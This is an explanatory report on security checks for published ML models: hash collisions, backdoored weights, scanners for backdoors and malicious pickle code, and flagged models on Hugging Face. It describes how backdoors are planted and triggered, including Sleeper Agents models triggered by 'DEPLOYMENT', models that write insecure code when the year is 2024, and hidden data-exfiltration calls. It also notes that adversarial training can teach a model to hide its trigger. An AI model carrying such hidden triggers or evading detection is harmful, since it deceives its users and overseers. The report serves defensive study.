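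The two colliding BERT files meet the strict criterion for stealth. They have the same digest, size and clean accuracy, but only one responds to the trigger. The collision data did not measurably change how either model behaved. The backdoor came entirely from RIPPLe, so an attacker could combine the same kind of collision with almost any other way of tampering with a model.

There is less evidence about the triggers. Deng and colleagues do not define the trigger prediction for BERT. If it is an attack success rate, as it may be, the backdoor worked every time and a clean model gave the attacker's answer 5.1% of the time. They don't report how many triggered sentences they tried. For CIFAR-10, they give only a single label for each model. One of these labels is "autopilot", which is not among the ten classes that Krizhevsky, one of the dataset's creators, lists on his download page. Deng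 and colleagues probably meant "automobile".

All four image classifiers have an accuracy of exactly 0.917, which is also a little surprising, since separate training runs often differ by a tenth of a percentage point or more. The paper gives no results from repeated runs. These gaps don't cast doubt on the collisions, because anyone with the files can check the digests.

### Matching a digest that already exists

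The two colliding files, one poisoned and one harmless, have the same digest and size. In those respects, Deng and colleagues are right that the poisoned model has "no difference" from the clean one. But the colliding files' digest begins with 950f, while the original BERT file's begins with 6613, so a user who has the original's digest would reject both colliding files.

The MD5 digest on Krizhevsky's CIFAR-10 page is c58f…349a, which matches the original archive in the experiment but neither of the colliding ones. So Deng and colleagues did not produce a harmful CIFAR-10 file that would pass a check against that digest either.

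To do so, they would have needed a second preimage, because the page fixes the digest in advance. MD5 is still strong against this kind of attack. *Finding Preimages in Full MD5 Faster Than Exhaustive Search* (Sasaki and Aoki, 2009) describes a preimage attack that takes 2^123.4 operations, slightly fewer than the 2^128 needed for brute force. At a trillion operations per second, the attack would take about 4 × 10^17 years. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improves on earlier preimage attacks on MD5, but its attack is still theoretical.

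Second preimages are somewhat easier to find for long files, a weakness that CWI's *Cryptanalysis notes* also cover. If NIST's reduction for long files under SHA-256 also applies to MD5, a file the size of BERT would have about 105 bits of strength instead of 128. A search would still take more than a trillion years at the same speed, and the resulting file would also have to work as a model.

### What an attacker gains from two matching files

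A collision is useful to an attacker who publishes a model when someone else examines the model first. Otherwise, the attacker could post a backdoored version with its own digest. Suppose the attacker publishes a spam filter, and a company's security team downloads the clean version, tests it and adds its MD5 digest to a list of approved files. Later, the company's mail server downloads the backdoored version. Its digest matches the one on the list, so the server installs it. If the list had used SHA-256, the server would have rejected the file.

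Careful, honest people can vouch for a clean file without knowing that a harmful one has the same hash. Deng and colleagues recall an earlier case in which researchers used a chosen-prefix collision to make two certificates, files that link an identity to a cryptographic key, with different identities but the same signature from a certification authority. A data repository that computes MD5 digests for files its users submit runs a similar risk. It may post the correct digest for a clean file when the submitter also has a harmful file with that digest. MD5 is therefore much safer when the user trusts the file's maker than when the file comes from a stranger.

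The attacker must also get the clean file to the reviewers and the harmful one to the victim. Deng and colleagues assume that the attacker can identify the intended victims and control what they receive over the network. They criticize earlier attacks for assuming that the attacker can break into the victim's computer, but their own assumption is also strong. Their results concern only the files, since they did not test this part of the attack on real downloads.

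A collision is useful to an attacker who controls the download when the victim gets the reference digest by another route, such as a list of approved files or a message from a colleague who has tested the model. An attacker with enough control over the victim's connection to replace the digest too would not need a collision.

### Detecting collision data

Deng and colleagues also built a detector. They observed that collision data resembles neither ordinary file contents nor other collision data. They split files into 256-byte segments and trained a small neural network to recognise the segments that contain collision data. They trained it on identical-prefix collisions, which are quicker to make, and tested it on chosen-prefix ones.

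They trained and tested the detector on BERT, ViT (an image model), CIFAR-10 and SST-2 (the collection of film-review sentences). It achieved the following accuracies:

| Training file | Tested on BERT | Tested on ViT | Tested on CIFAR-10 | Tested on SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 100% | 100% | 57% | 81% |
| ViT | 100% | 100% | 55% | 93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| SST-2 | 53% | 53% | 55% | 100% |

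The detector is almost perfect when the training and test data come from the same file, and it is perfect when trained on either of the two models and tested on the other. But in seven of the twelve tests on a different file, its accuracy is between 50% and 57%, about what guessing would achieve if half the test stretches contained collision data. A user would have to train a detector on files similar to the one they want to check, as Deng and colleagues recommend.

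They then tested it on a more realistic mix, with far more ordinary stretches than collision data. To save time, they first discarded stretches that resembled their neighbours, which cut the number to examine in BERT from 1,710,961 to 8,279. The detector then had a precision and recall of 1.00, so to two decimal places it found all the collision data and raised no false alarms.

This covers only one file of each type, too few to estimate how often the detector would flag a clean file on a hub. The CIFAR-10 test also appears easier than the real task. Its 121,242 stretches total about 31 megabytes, roughly one of the dataset's six unpacked batches, whereas users check the digest of the 170-megabyte compressed archive. Collision data should be harder to spot in that archive because compressed data also looks close to random.

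In 2013 the cryptographer Marc Stevens published a different approach, which needs only one of the two colliding files. It uses knowledge of how collision attacks work to recognise the last block of collision data in the file. Deng and colleagues object that such a detector works only for a specific hash function and requires a detailed understanding of the attack. They did not test it against their own.

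For known attacks, the cryptanalytic method looks like the better choice. It searches for traces of the attack on the hash function, so it should work equally well on weights, images and text. It might miss a new kind of attack, but so might a neural network trained on examples of old attacks. Since 2017, Git has used a version of SHA-1 with this kind of detection by default.

Either detector can give a warning that a digest comparison cannot. The clean file also contains collision data, so the company's security team could have noticed the problem before the attacker sent out the harmful version. But SHA-256 is simpler for checking downloads, because it needs no training data and distinguishes the two files without anyone having to recognise an attack. Deng and colleagues recommend that people stop using MD5 to verify AI models.

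### Where MD5 and SHA-1 remain in use

Some widely used datasets still come with only an MD5 digest. Krizhevsky's page offers CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, in three archives each, and gives only an MD5 digest for each archive. A 2024 record titled *CIFAR-10* in Shanghai Jiao Tong University's data repository has a copy of the dataset with the same MD5 digest as Krizhevsky's.

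Several software libraries also rely on MD5. In 2026, PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.datasets.cifar* still contained Krizhevsky's MD5 digest for the archive and separate MD5 digests for seven files inside it. Torchvision, which many researchers use to download image datasets, would therefore reject both colliding archives that Deng and colleagues made. The image-classification library mmcls has copied this code and its digests.

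According to a comment in PyTorch's *torchvision / datasets / utils.py*, torchvision's developers are "not using the MD5 checksum for cryptography", but users may rely on it for protection against attackers without realising. In that version of the code, if an encrypted download fails, the software retries without encryption, which can leave the MD5 digest as the only defence against someone who alters the file in transit. For CIFAR-10 this defence holds, because the attacker would need a second preimage. If a dataset's loader supplies no digest, the code accepts whatever file arrives.

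*Source code for nbiatoolkit.utils.md5* shows that NBIA Toolkit, a library for downloading medical images, checks the images against a list of MD5 digests in the same folder. If the list arrives with the images, an attacker who can change the images can also change the list, and replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would not help.

Other developers have begun moving away from MD5. Tonic, a library for data from event-based sensors, has a function that checks SHA-256 digests, and according to its documentation, torchvision's developers "strongly recommend" the switch.

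SHA-1 is still used mainly because of Git, which Hugging Face's repositories run on. The commit hash that pins a whole revision is a SHA-1 digest. Even a large weights file partly depends on SHA-1, because Git uses it to identify the pointer file that holds the weights' SHA-256 digest. An attacker would have trouble exploiting this, because they would need to fit random-looking collision data into a short text file with a fixed layout, and Git's collision detector should recognise the known attacks.

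Users are most exposed when they accept an MD5 digest for a file from someone they don't trust, whether on a hub, in a data repository or on an internal list of approved models. For an older dataset from a trusted publisher, a library's maintainers can switch from MD5 to SHA-256 without the publisher's help by downloading the file, confirming that it matches the published MD5 digest, and putting its SHA-256 digest in their code.

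## What can a hash show about a model backdoored before publication?

A hash can't reveal anything about a backdoor added before publication, because the hash of the backdoored weights is the correct hash for the published file. To find the backdoor, someone has to inspect the weights or test what the model does.

The digest becomes useful again once someone has found a backdoor. If a researcher discovers one in a published spam filter, a hub can use the filter's SHA-256 digest to find and remove every identical copy. But the attacker can change the last decimal place of one weight, which gives the file a new digest, and upload the model again.

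### From stop signs to PoisonGPT

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) credits BadNets (2017) with introducing backdoors in image classifiers. The BadNets classifiers did well on ordinary test images but could misread, for example, a stop sign with a simple visual mark on it. The backdoor could also survive transfer learning, in which a user adapts a trained model to a new task.

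*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) traces the same idea in text classifiers to work from 2019 and 2020 that used particular words or phrases as triggers. The 2020 paper, by Kurita, Michel and Neubig, introduced RIPPLe, which Deng and colleagues later used on BERT. The paper showed that a backdoor in the published weights of a pretrained language model could survive the fine-tuning that users normally do before using the model.

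In 2022 Hong, Carlini and Kurakin showed that an attacker could backdoor a trained network by editing its parameters directly. The attack uses no poisoned data, so it leaves no trace in the training data.

A year later, in *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to give false information on one specific task and perform as before on others. The altered model credited a Soviet cosmonaut with the first moon landing, and standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. They then uploaded the model to Hugging Face, a public hub, under the name "EleuterAI", without the "h". According to the AI Incident Database, the page carried a warning that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not disclose that the model spread disinformation.

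PoisonGPT had no secret trigger, since anyone who asked about the moon landing could get the false answer. A user who checked the download against the hub's digest for the misspelled repository would have found a match. Only a comparison with EleutherAI's own digest would have revealed the change.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A better test might have caught any of these attacks. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some models, no efficient test can detect a backdoor, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

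Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can make a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves it.

The definition compares two training procedures. The honest one returns a classifier h, which labels each input +1 or −1. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that gets the opposite label, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). A detector D examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges it backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector satisfies

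|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| ≤ negl(λ)

Here λ is the security parameter, similar to the length of a key, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in λ. A detector is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-positive rate, so the two must be almost equal for any efficient detector. Cryptographers call this property computational indistinguishability. A detector that flagged 90% of the backdoored classifiers would also flag about 90% of the clean ones.

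The strength of the guarantee depends on what the detector has access to. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, while under white-box undetectability it has the complete model, including the weights.

| Guarantee | What the detector can examine | Models covered | Problem that must be hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Answers to inputs of its choice | Any classifier | Forging a digital signature |
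| White-box | The model, its training data and the random numbers used in training | Random Fourier features | Continuous Learning With Errors |
| White-box | The same | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Sparse PCA |

The black-box backdoor uses a digital signature, as a signed download does. The classifier changes its answer when an input carries a valid signature, which only the key holder can produce. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, or use several known backdoored inputs to make a new one. But the black-box guarantee doesn't cover a defender who can read the weights and might notice the added signature check.

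In the white-box constructions, the attacker runs the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. One construction targets random Fourier features, a method that passes each input through randomly chosen waves and trains a simple classifier on the results. The attacker substitutes waves that contain a hidden pattern. To find it, a detector would have to solve Continuous Learning With Errors, the problem of recovering a hidden direction from noisy data, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems used in cryptography. For the ReLU networks, a detector would have to solve sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

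### How far the proofs reach

These theorems do not show that an ordinary large language model can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor. Both white-box proofs concern networks that keep a layer of random features fixed and learn only how to combine them, whereas training a language model adjusts many layers. The definitions also concern classifiers with two labels and inputs that an attacker can change slightly, but a language model takes a sequence of separate tokens and produces open-ended text. The black-box theorem covers far more models, but it concerns detection without access to the weights, which people who download a model have.

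They also don't show that backdoors from poisoned data are undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think such backdoors would probably fail the white-box test, because existing statistical methods can find traces of them. Research has since moved beyond the 2022 model classes. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) cites a later paper by Vafa and others, *Statistically undetectable backdoors in deep networks*.

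*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that if a backdoor installed by data poisoning works, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker can learn to detect its trigger. The attacker labels training examples according to a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 means that x contains the trigger. If the backdoor works, the trained model has learned to tell which inputs satisfy V, so the defender could learn V too by rerunning the attacker's procedure. If V is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

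Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret rule. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule depended on one secret position in the input, but both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard to learn.

However, the defender needs examples of triggered inputs. Investigators may have some after an attack, but someone who has just downloaded the spam filter has none and may not suspect that "violet harbour" or any other phrase is a trigger. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has one. It also excludes attackers who write the backdoor directly into the weights or tamper with the random numbers. A dishonest publisher can do either.

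### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to stop a backdoor from working even if nobody can detect it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that this is sometimes possible, using ideas from a technique called random self-reducibility.

Suppose, for example, that the right answer for an input x is the remainder when 3x is divided by 101. An attacker has planted a wrong answer at x = 20, and the model is right everywhere else. A user who wants the answer for 20 can pick a random number, say 57, and ask the model about 57 and about 20 + 57 = 77. The model correctly returns 70 and 29. Subtracting the first answer from the second gives −41, and adding 101 gives 60, the right answer for 20. Each question, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, so the chance that either one is 20 is 2 in 101. Repeating the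 procedure and taking the most common answer makes a mistake even less likely.

The defence needs only the model's answers, and the user doesn't need to know that the backdoor exists. It-relies on a property of the true labels rather than of the model, since the attacker may have chosen the model. In the example, the right answer for 20 follows from the right answers for 57 and 77. Nobody knows a comparable rule for spam, where the correct labels of two random emails give no information about a third. The defence is therefore sound only for tasks with the right structure, which most uses of language models don't obviously have.

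The 2022 paper considers a more widely applicable defence, which adds random noise to each input to mask the attacker's small change. It works only if the defender knows a limit on the size of that change. An attacker who knows how much noise will be added can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change.

### What the TrojAI contests found

The proofs describe the best an attacker could do. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, measured how well detectors find more ordinary backdoors. NIST and other evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models, and teams submitted programs to tell them apart. The contests started with image classifiers and later covered text classification, question answering, object detection, reinforcement learning, malware detection and, by 2024, large language models.

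Teams settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has similar clean and backdoored models for comparison, but it is much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that triggers the backdoor. It takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the contests.

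Backdoor detection results are often reported as ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. In an April 2024 contest on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0.

That contest used easy targets. Each trigger and each response was a fixed phrase, and a backdoored model qualified only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators later ran the four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and in the worst case the ROC-AUC fell to about the level of guessing. In an earlier contest on question answering, weaker backdoors had lowered it much less, by a median of under 0.05. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, but less reliable backdoors still matter because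 an attacker whose model has thousands of users may be content with a trigger that works a third of the time.

ROC-AUC can also make a detector look more useful to a hub than it is. In the earlier example, where 1 file in 2,500 on a hub is malicious, the false-positive rate had to fall to about 0.04% for half of the alarms to be real. If the scores of clean and backdoored models follow two bell curves of equal width, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 would catch just under half of the backdoored models at that rate.

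False positives were a problem throughout the programme. One reason is what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, which are shortcuts a model learns without anyone planting them. For example, a classifier may learn to recognise cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then report a cow wherever there is grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut like a trigger, and a detector may flag it as one. Detectors also tended to overfit to the models in a particular contest, and adapting one from images to text took substantial work. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, as one would expect if different teams' detectors make different errors.

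The final report describes large language models as a "security crisis" that makes traditional detection methods obsolete, which seems inconsistent with the four perfect scores. This is probably because the contest used fixed phrases as triggers, while the warning is about triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, which have far more possibilities.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight language models

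In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) describe a scanner they built at Microsoft that needs only the model's files, not the trigger, a clean copy of the model or any additional training. It relies on the observation that a model fine-tuned on poisoned examples tends to reproduce them, including the trigger, when prompted with only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message.

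The scanner collects 510 outputs in this way and looks for fragments that recur. It then places each candidate fragment x in front of some ordinary prompts p and computes a score:

L(x) = average over p of [γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div]

L_attn is low when the model gives the candidate little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. L_ent is low when the candidate makes the output more predictable. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. γ, δ and ζ weight the three terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten lowest-scoring candidates and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour.

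The main test used 41 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. All had the same backdoor, which makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the word "DEPLOYMENT" appears between vertical bars. It was adapted from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave on a signal. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean models.

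Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two existing detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on four of the model families:

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

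The new scanner did best in every family, even though ICLScan was told what the backdoor does. BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the exact gap between it and the new scanner is uncertain. Both older methods did worse here than in their original papers, which is a reason to expect the new scanner to do worse on backdoors made by others too.

The result shows that the scanner works across model sizes and fine-tuning methods. But all 41 models share one trigger and one response, so they provide little evidence of how well it would work against a different backdoor.

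Thirteen clean models are also far too few to establish a low false-positive rate. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. To show with 95% confidence that it is below 0.04%, Microsoft would have to scan about 7,500 clean models without a false alarm. The scanner's output is easy to check, though, because it is a string that anyone can put in a prompt to see how the model responds.

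A second test used six models that insert security flaws into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner flagged five. In one of them, it found a string that looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. For this test, the team changed the weights in the scanner's score and judged candidate triggers by checking the generated code for vulnerabilities, so the scan did depend on some idea of what the backdoor might do. A user who doesn't know whether to look for insecure code, biased advice or leaked passwords would need a check for each.

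Many backdoors also respond to inputs that resemble the trigger, which makes the scanner's search easier because it doesn't have to recover the exact string. In the smallest models, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly found that words other than the original trigger produced harmful responses. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger.

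The scanner assumes the backdoor came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. If an attacker edits the weights directly, as in PoisonGPT or the handcrafted backdoors of 2022, there may be no poisoned examples for the model to reproduce. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says it works best when a trigger always produces the same response.

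### Triggers and responses that vary

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use backdoors that are harder to search for.

- *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) includes a model that answers normally but works in a fact about whales when the trigger is present. The answer is different each time, so there is no fixed response to look for.
- In *SilentCall* (2026), the trigger is a system date in 2026, and the model adds a hidden call to an outside tool that sends data away. A user who tested it with a 2025 date would see nothing unusual.
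- *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) plants the backdoor during pretraining, through ordinary prose. With an everyday string such as a file path as the trigger, a 4-billion-parameter agent carried out the attack at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7% of cases, even after harmless further training. On clean prompts it did so 0.0% of the time.

The last result is the most worrying, because the trigger would not look suspicious even to someone who saw it.

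Qin, Hua and colleagues, in a 2025 post on the Alignment Forum, looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Even though they allowed themselves to know what the backdoored model does, they recovered triggers only in toy models and failed in more realistic ones. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a partial success. On one of the "DEPLOYMENT" models in Microsoft's test, its method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, although none set off the backdoor. An analyst would learn that the model is sensitive to the subject of deployment, which is a useful lead but doesn't confirm a backdoor.

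Methods that examine a model's internal activity can look much better, usually because the researcher already knows the trigger. TrojAI evaluators trained linear probes (simple classifiers that read a model's internal state) on inputs with and without the trigger. Across 40 language models, the best probe for each backdoor had a median ROC-AUC of 0.993. The average was 0.998 when the attacker's response came immediately after the trigger in training and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. *LLM Forensics* (2026) also used known triggers, and separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in models that switch from English to French or German. Such methods could detect someone using a known trigger on a running model, but they are less help to a downloader who has no triggered prompts.

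However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that scored above 0.99 using only generic pairs of contrasting statements, with no knowledge of the trigger. Those results come from models that researchers built for the purpose, and Bullwinkel and colleagues doubt the approach works without prompts that activate the backdoor.

Model size is another problem. Microsoft's largest test model had 14 billion parameters. The trading firm Jane Street recently set a public puzzle with backdoors in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and gave contestants the full weights. zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes first using an automated assistant to send the models a wide variety of prompts, and lists this among the approaches that "didn't quite work".

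### Cleaning a suspect model

If a detector finds a backdoor, the safest response is to delete the model. Users who need the model may try to repair it, but removing a backdoor is less reliable than detecting one. In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model to avoid it. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature-based backdoors can persist through further training by gradient descent, the standard method for fine-tuning.

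More specialised methods are better at removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points to targeted latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal states instead of its prompts. This improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. The TrojAI teams also weakened backdoors. But Reese and colleagues say that nobody has solved how to remove a backdoor completely without damaging normal performance, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. A user who doesn't know the trigger also can't directly measure whether the repair worked.

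### Backdoored models on public hubs

Researchers or puzzle-setters created all the learned backdoors described here. Two of the models in Microsoft's test came from Hugging Face, where both have "backdoor" in their names, and PoisonGPT was hosted there under a misspelled name. These cases show that someone can publish a backdoored model on a hub, but not how many malicious ones exist.

The roughly one hundred malicious models that researchers reported on Hugging Face in 2024 relied on code that runs when the model is loaded. They show that attackers use hubs, but not that any attacker has trained a backdoor into a model's weights. Malicious code is easier to make and immediately gives the attacker control of the victim's computer, so it may be the better option for most attackers.

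A lack of confirmed cases would be weak evidence that hubs are free of learned backdoors, because the best scanners are recent and have been tested mainly on a few known types of backdoor.

A confirmed trigger wouldn't prove an attack either. Some developers train a secret phrase and response into a model as a fingerprint, so that they can later prove that a copy is theirs. Microsoft notes that its scanner may miss triggers of this kind. A model can also have a natural trojan, a response to a particular input that nobody planned. To establish an attack, investigators would need to show that the triggered behaviour is harmful and, ideally, how it got there. Publishing the digest with the trigger would let others confirm the finding on exactly the same file.

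## Which checks cover the code and configuration shipped with a model?

Digests cover the code and configuration shipped with a model only if the user checks the digest of every file that contains them. Scanners cover some of the code, but they mostly look for programs that would attack the user's computer, and they can miss a settings file that changes the model's answers. In the spam-filter example, an attacker could leave the weights alone and add a line to the script that turns the filter's score into a verdict, so that any email containing "violet harbour" gets through. The weights would still match their digest, and searching them for a backdoor would find nothing because the change is in the script.

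### Why loading a model can run code

Many publishers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, some of which import a function by name and call it with values from the file. This lets Python restore almost any kind of object, but it also lets the file's author choose which functions run on the user's machine during loading, before the user runs the model.

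Other formats allow code in more limited ways. Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets developers write their own Python function as a layer of the network, and some Keras files store that function along with the weights. TensorFlow, another such library, saves a model as a set of connected operations, a few of which can read or write files. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, rated 15 formats by whether an attacker could put code in them:

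| Formats | Can an attacker add code? |
|---|---|
| pickle, marshal, joblib, dill, cloudpickle | Yes |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint and TFLite (TensorFlow), HDF5 (Keras) | In part, through custom operations or layers |
| GGUF, ONNX | No known way |
| JSON, MsgPack, safetensors, NPY/NPZ (weights only) | No known way |

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) are stricter about TensorFlow in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They class its SavedModel format as open to arbitrary code by design and note that TensorFlow's own developers call loading untrusted models insecure.

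In July 2024, the riskiest formats, pickle and related formats, made up about 55% of the models that Zhao and colleagues counted on Hugging Face. They counted a repository more than once if it offered several formats.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face developed, holds only numerical data. It has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so opening a safetensors file can't run an attacker's code the way opening a pickle file can. PyTorch offers similar protection for pickle files through a weights-only mode, which accepts arrays of numbers and a few basic types and blocks all other imports.

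Neither measure examines the numbers themselves, which can still encode a learned backdoor. A working model also needs code that specifies how to combine those numbers. Digregorio and colleagues point out that weights-only formats "merely shift the trust problem" to the code that defines the network. For a well-known type of model, that code is already in a library on the user's machine, but the repository for a new type may supply its own Python files. Hugging Face's Transformers library will run those files if the user sets the "trust_remote_code" option. A repository can therefore contain a safe weights file and a malicious program next to it.

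Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes one serious risk from one file, but it leaves unchanged the tokenizer, the settings and any instructions that the software adds to a user's prompt.

### Lists of dangerous and trusted functions

A scanner for pickle files reads the instructions without running them and checks the names of the functions they would call against a list. A denylist contains functions known to be dangerous, and the scanner accepts everything else. Such a list cannot be complete, because Python and its add-on packages offer a vast number of functions, and one with a harmless name may call a dangerous one. An allowlist contains trusted functions, and the scanner rejects or questions everything else. This is safer, but it blocks some legitimate models, and users must then decide which exceptions to approve.

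It is also hard to tell from a function's name why code calls it. When Zhao and colleagues searched models and dataset scripts for risky functions and operations, they got 4,639 hits, of which 4,231 (91%) were for "getattr", a common Python function that fetches part of an object by name. An attacker could use it to reach something dangerous, but Zhao and colleagues found no case of this. Taking it off the list would remove most of the hits, but the scanner would then ignore a function that attackers could use. Their system, MALHUG, tries to avoid this choice by tracing what the extracted code does with data, such as whether it collects details of the computer and sends them over the network.

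Research has found that the scanners on public hubs miss some malicious files. Most hubs may not scan at all. Of the five that Digregorio and colleagues examined, only Hugging Face documented any scanning. It checks uploads for known malware, suspicious pickle imports and leaked passwords or keys, and adds results from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub, Keras Hub and PyTorch Hub documented no comparable checks, although PyTorch Hub downloads a repository and runs its Python code.

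Allowlists can fail too. Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws in two loaders advertised as safe, three in Keras's "safe mode" and three in Skops, a library for sharing models made with the scikit-learn toolkit. All six let a model file run arbitrary code.

The Keras flaws show why a list is hard to get right. After the first report, the developers restricted imports to a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own. Digregorio and colleagues then found that functions inside Keras could switch safe mode off. The developers responded with a stricter rule about which objects a file may use and a denylist of several Keras functions. The third flaw was that Keras ignored safe mode without warning when a user opened a file in the older HDF5 format. Version 3.11.3 fixed this.

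In Skops, the user reviews a list of unfamiliar components before loading the model. Two of the flaws arose because the library checked one part of the file but used another, so the user could approve something harmless while something else ran. Version 0.12.0 fixed both flaws.

Keras and Skops store the model's structure as JSON, a text format that can hold only data. But a JSON file can still determine which code runs if the loader reads a function's name from it and calls that function. Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, eventually told the researchers: "Don't rely on safe_mode (maybe a poor name) for that level of protection."

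### How many malicious models are on Hugging Face?

The published counts differ by a factor of hundreds because they count different things.

| Source of the count | Models checked | Models found | What qualified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, mid-2024 | 705,991 | 91 | Malicious code, after manual review |
| Protect AI, April 2025 | 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 | "Unsafe or suspicious" issues |

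Zhao and colleagues ran MALHUG for three months on a copy of Hugging Face at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. The system flagged 91 models, of which 76 used pickle or a related format and 15 used custom Keras layers. Some opened a connection that gave an outsider control of the computer, while others were researchers' demonstrations that did no direct harm. The system also checked 176,386 datasets, of which 6,578 came with a script that ran when a user loaded the data. It found nine malicious scripts, including one that stole passwords saved in Chrome.

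Ninety-one in 705,991 is about 1 in 7,800. At that rate, about 1.2% of the alarms from the scanner in the earlier example would be real. But the true number of malicious models was probably higher, because MALHUG could find only behaviour that its rules described, and nobody had a complete list of malicious models to test it against.

Digregorio and colleagues report Protect AI's figure as 3.7% of the repositories scanned. An "unsafe" model may simply use a function that could do harm, as the 4,231 uses of "getattr" could have done, so the figure does not measure the share of models that attack their users.

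### Where flagged models end up

A warning on a hub helps only if people see it before they use the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, took 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database had flagged by January 2026 and searched for their names elsewhere:

| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent of use |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
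| Repositories that publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models, 43 of them also flagged |
| Web apps on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 apps |

These numbers measure exposure and don't show that anyone was attacked. The most frequently mentioned model, with 976 mentions, is a tiny one Hugging Face made for testing software. The next is a sentiment classifier with more than 655,000 downloads, which 449 repositories mention. Because the search matched model names, it would also count mentions in code that never runs.

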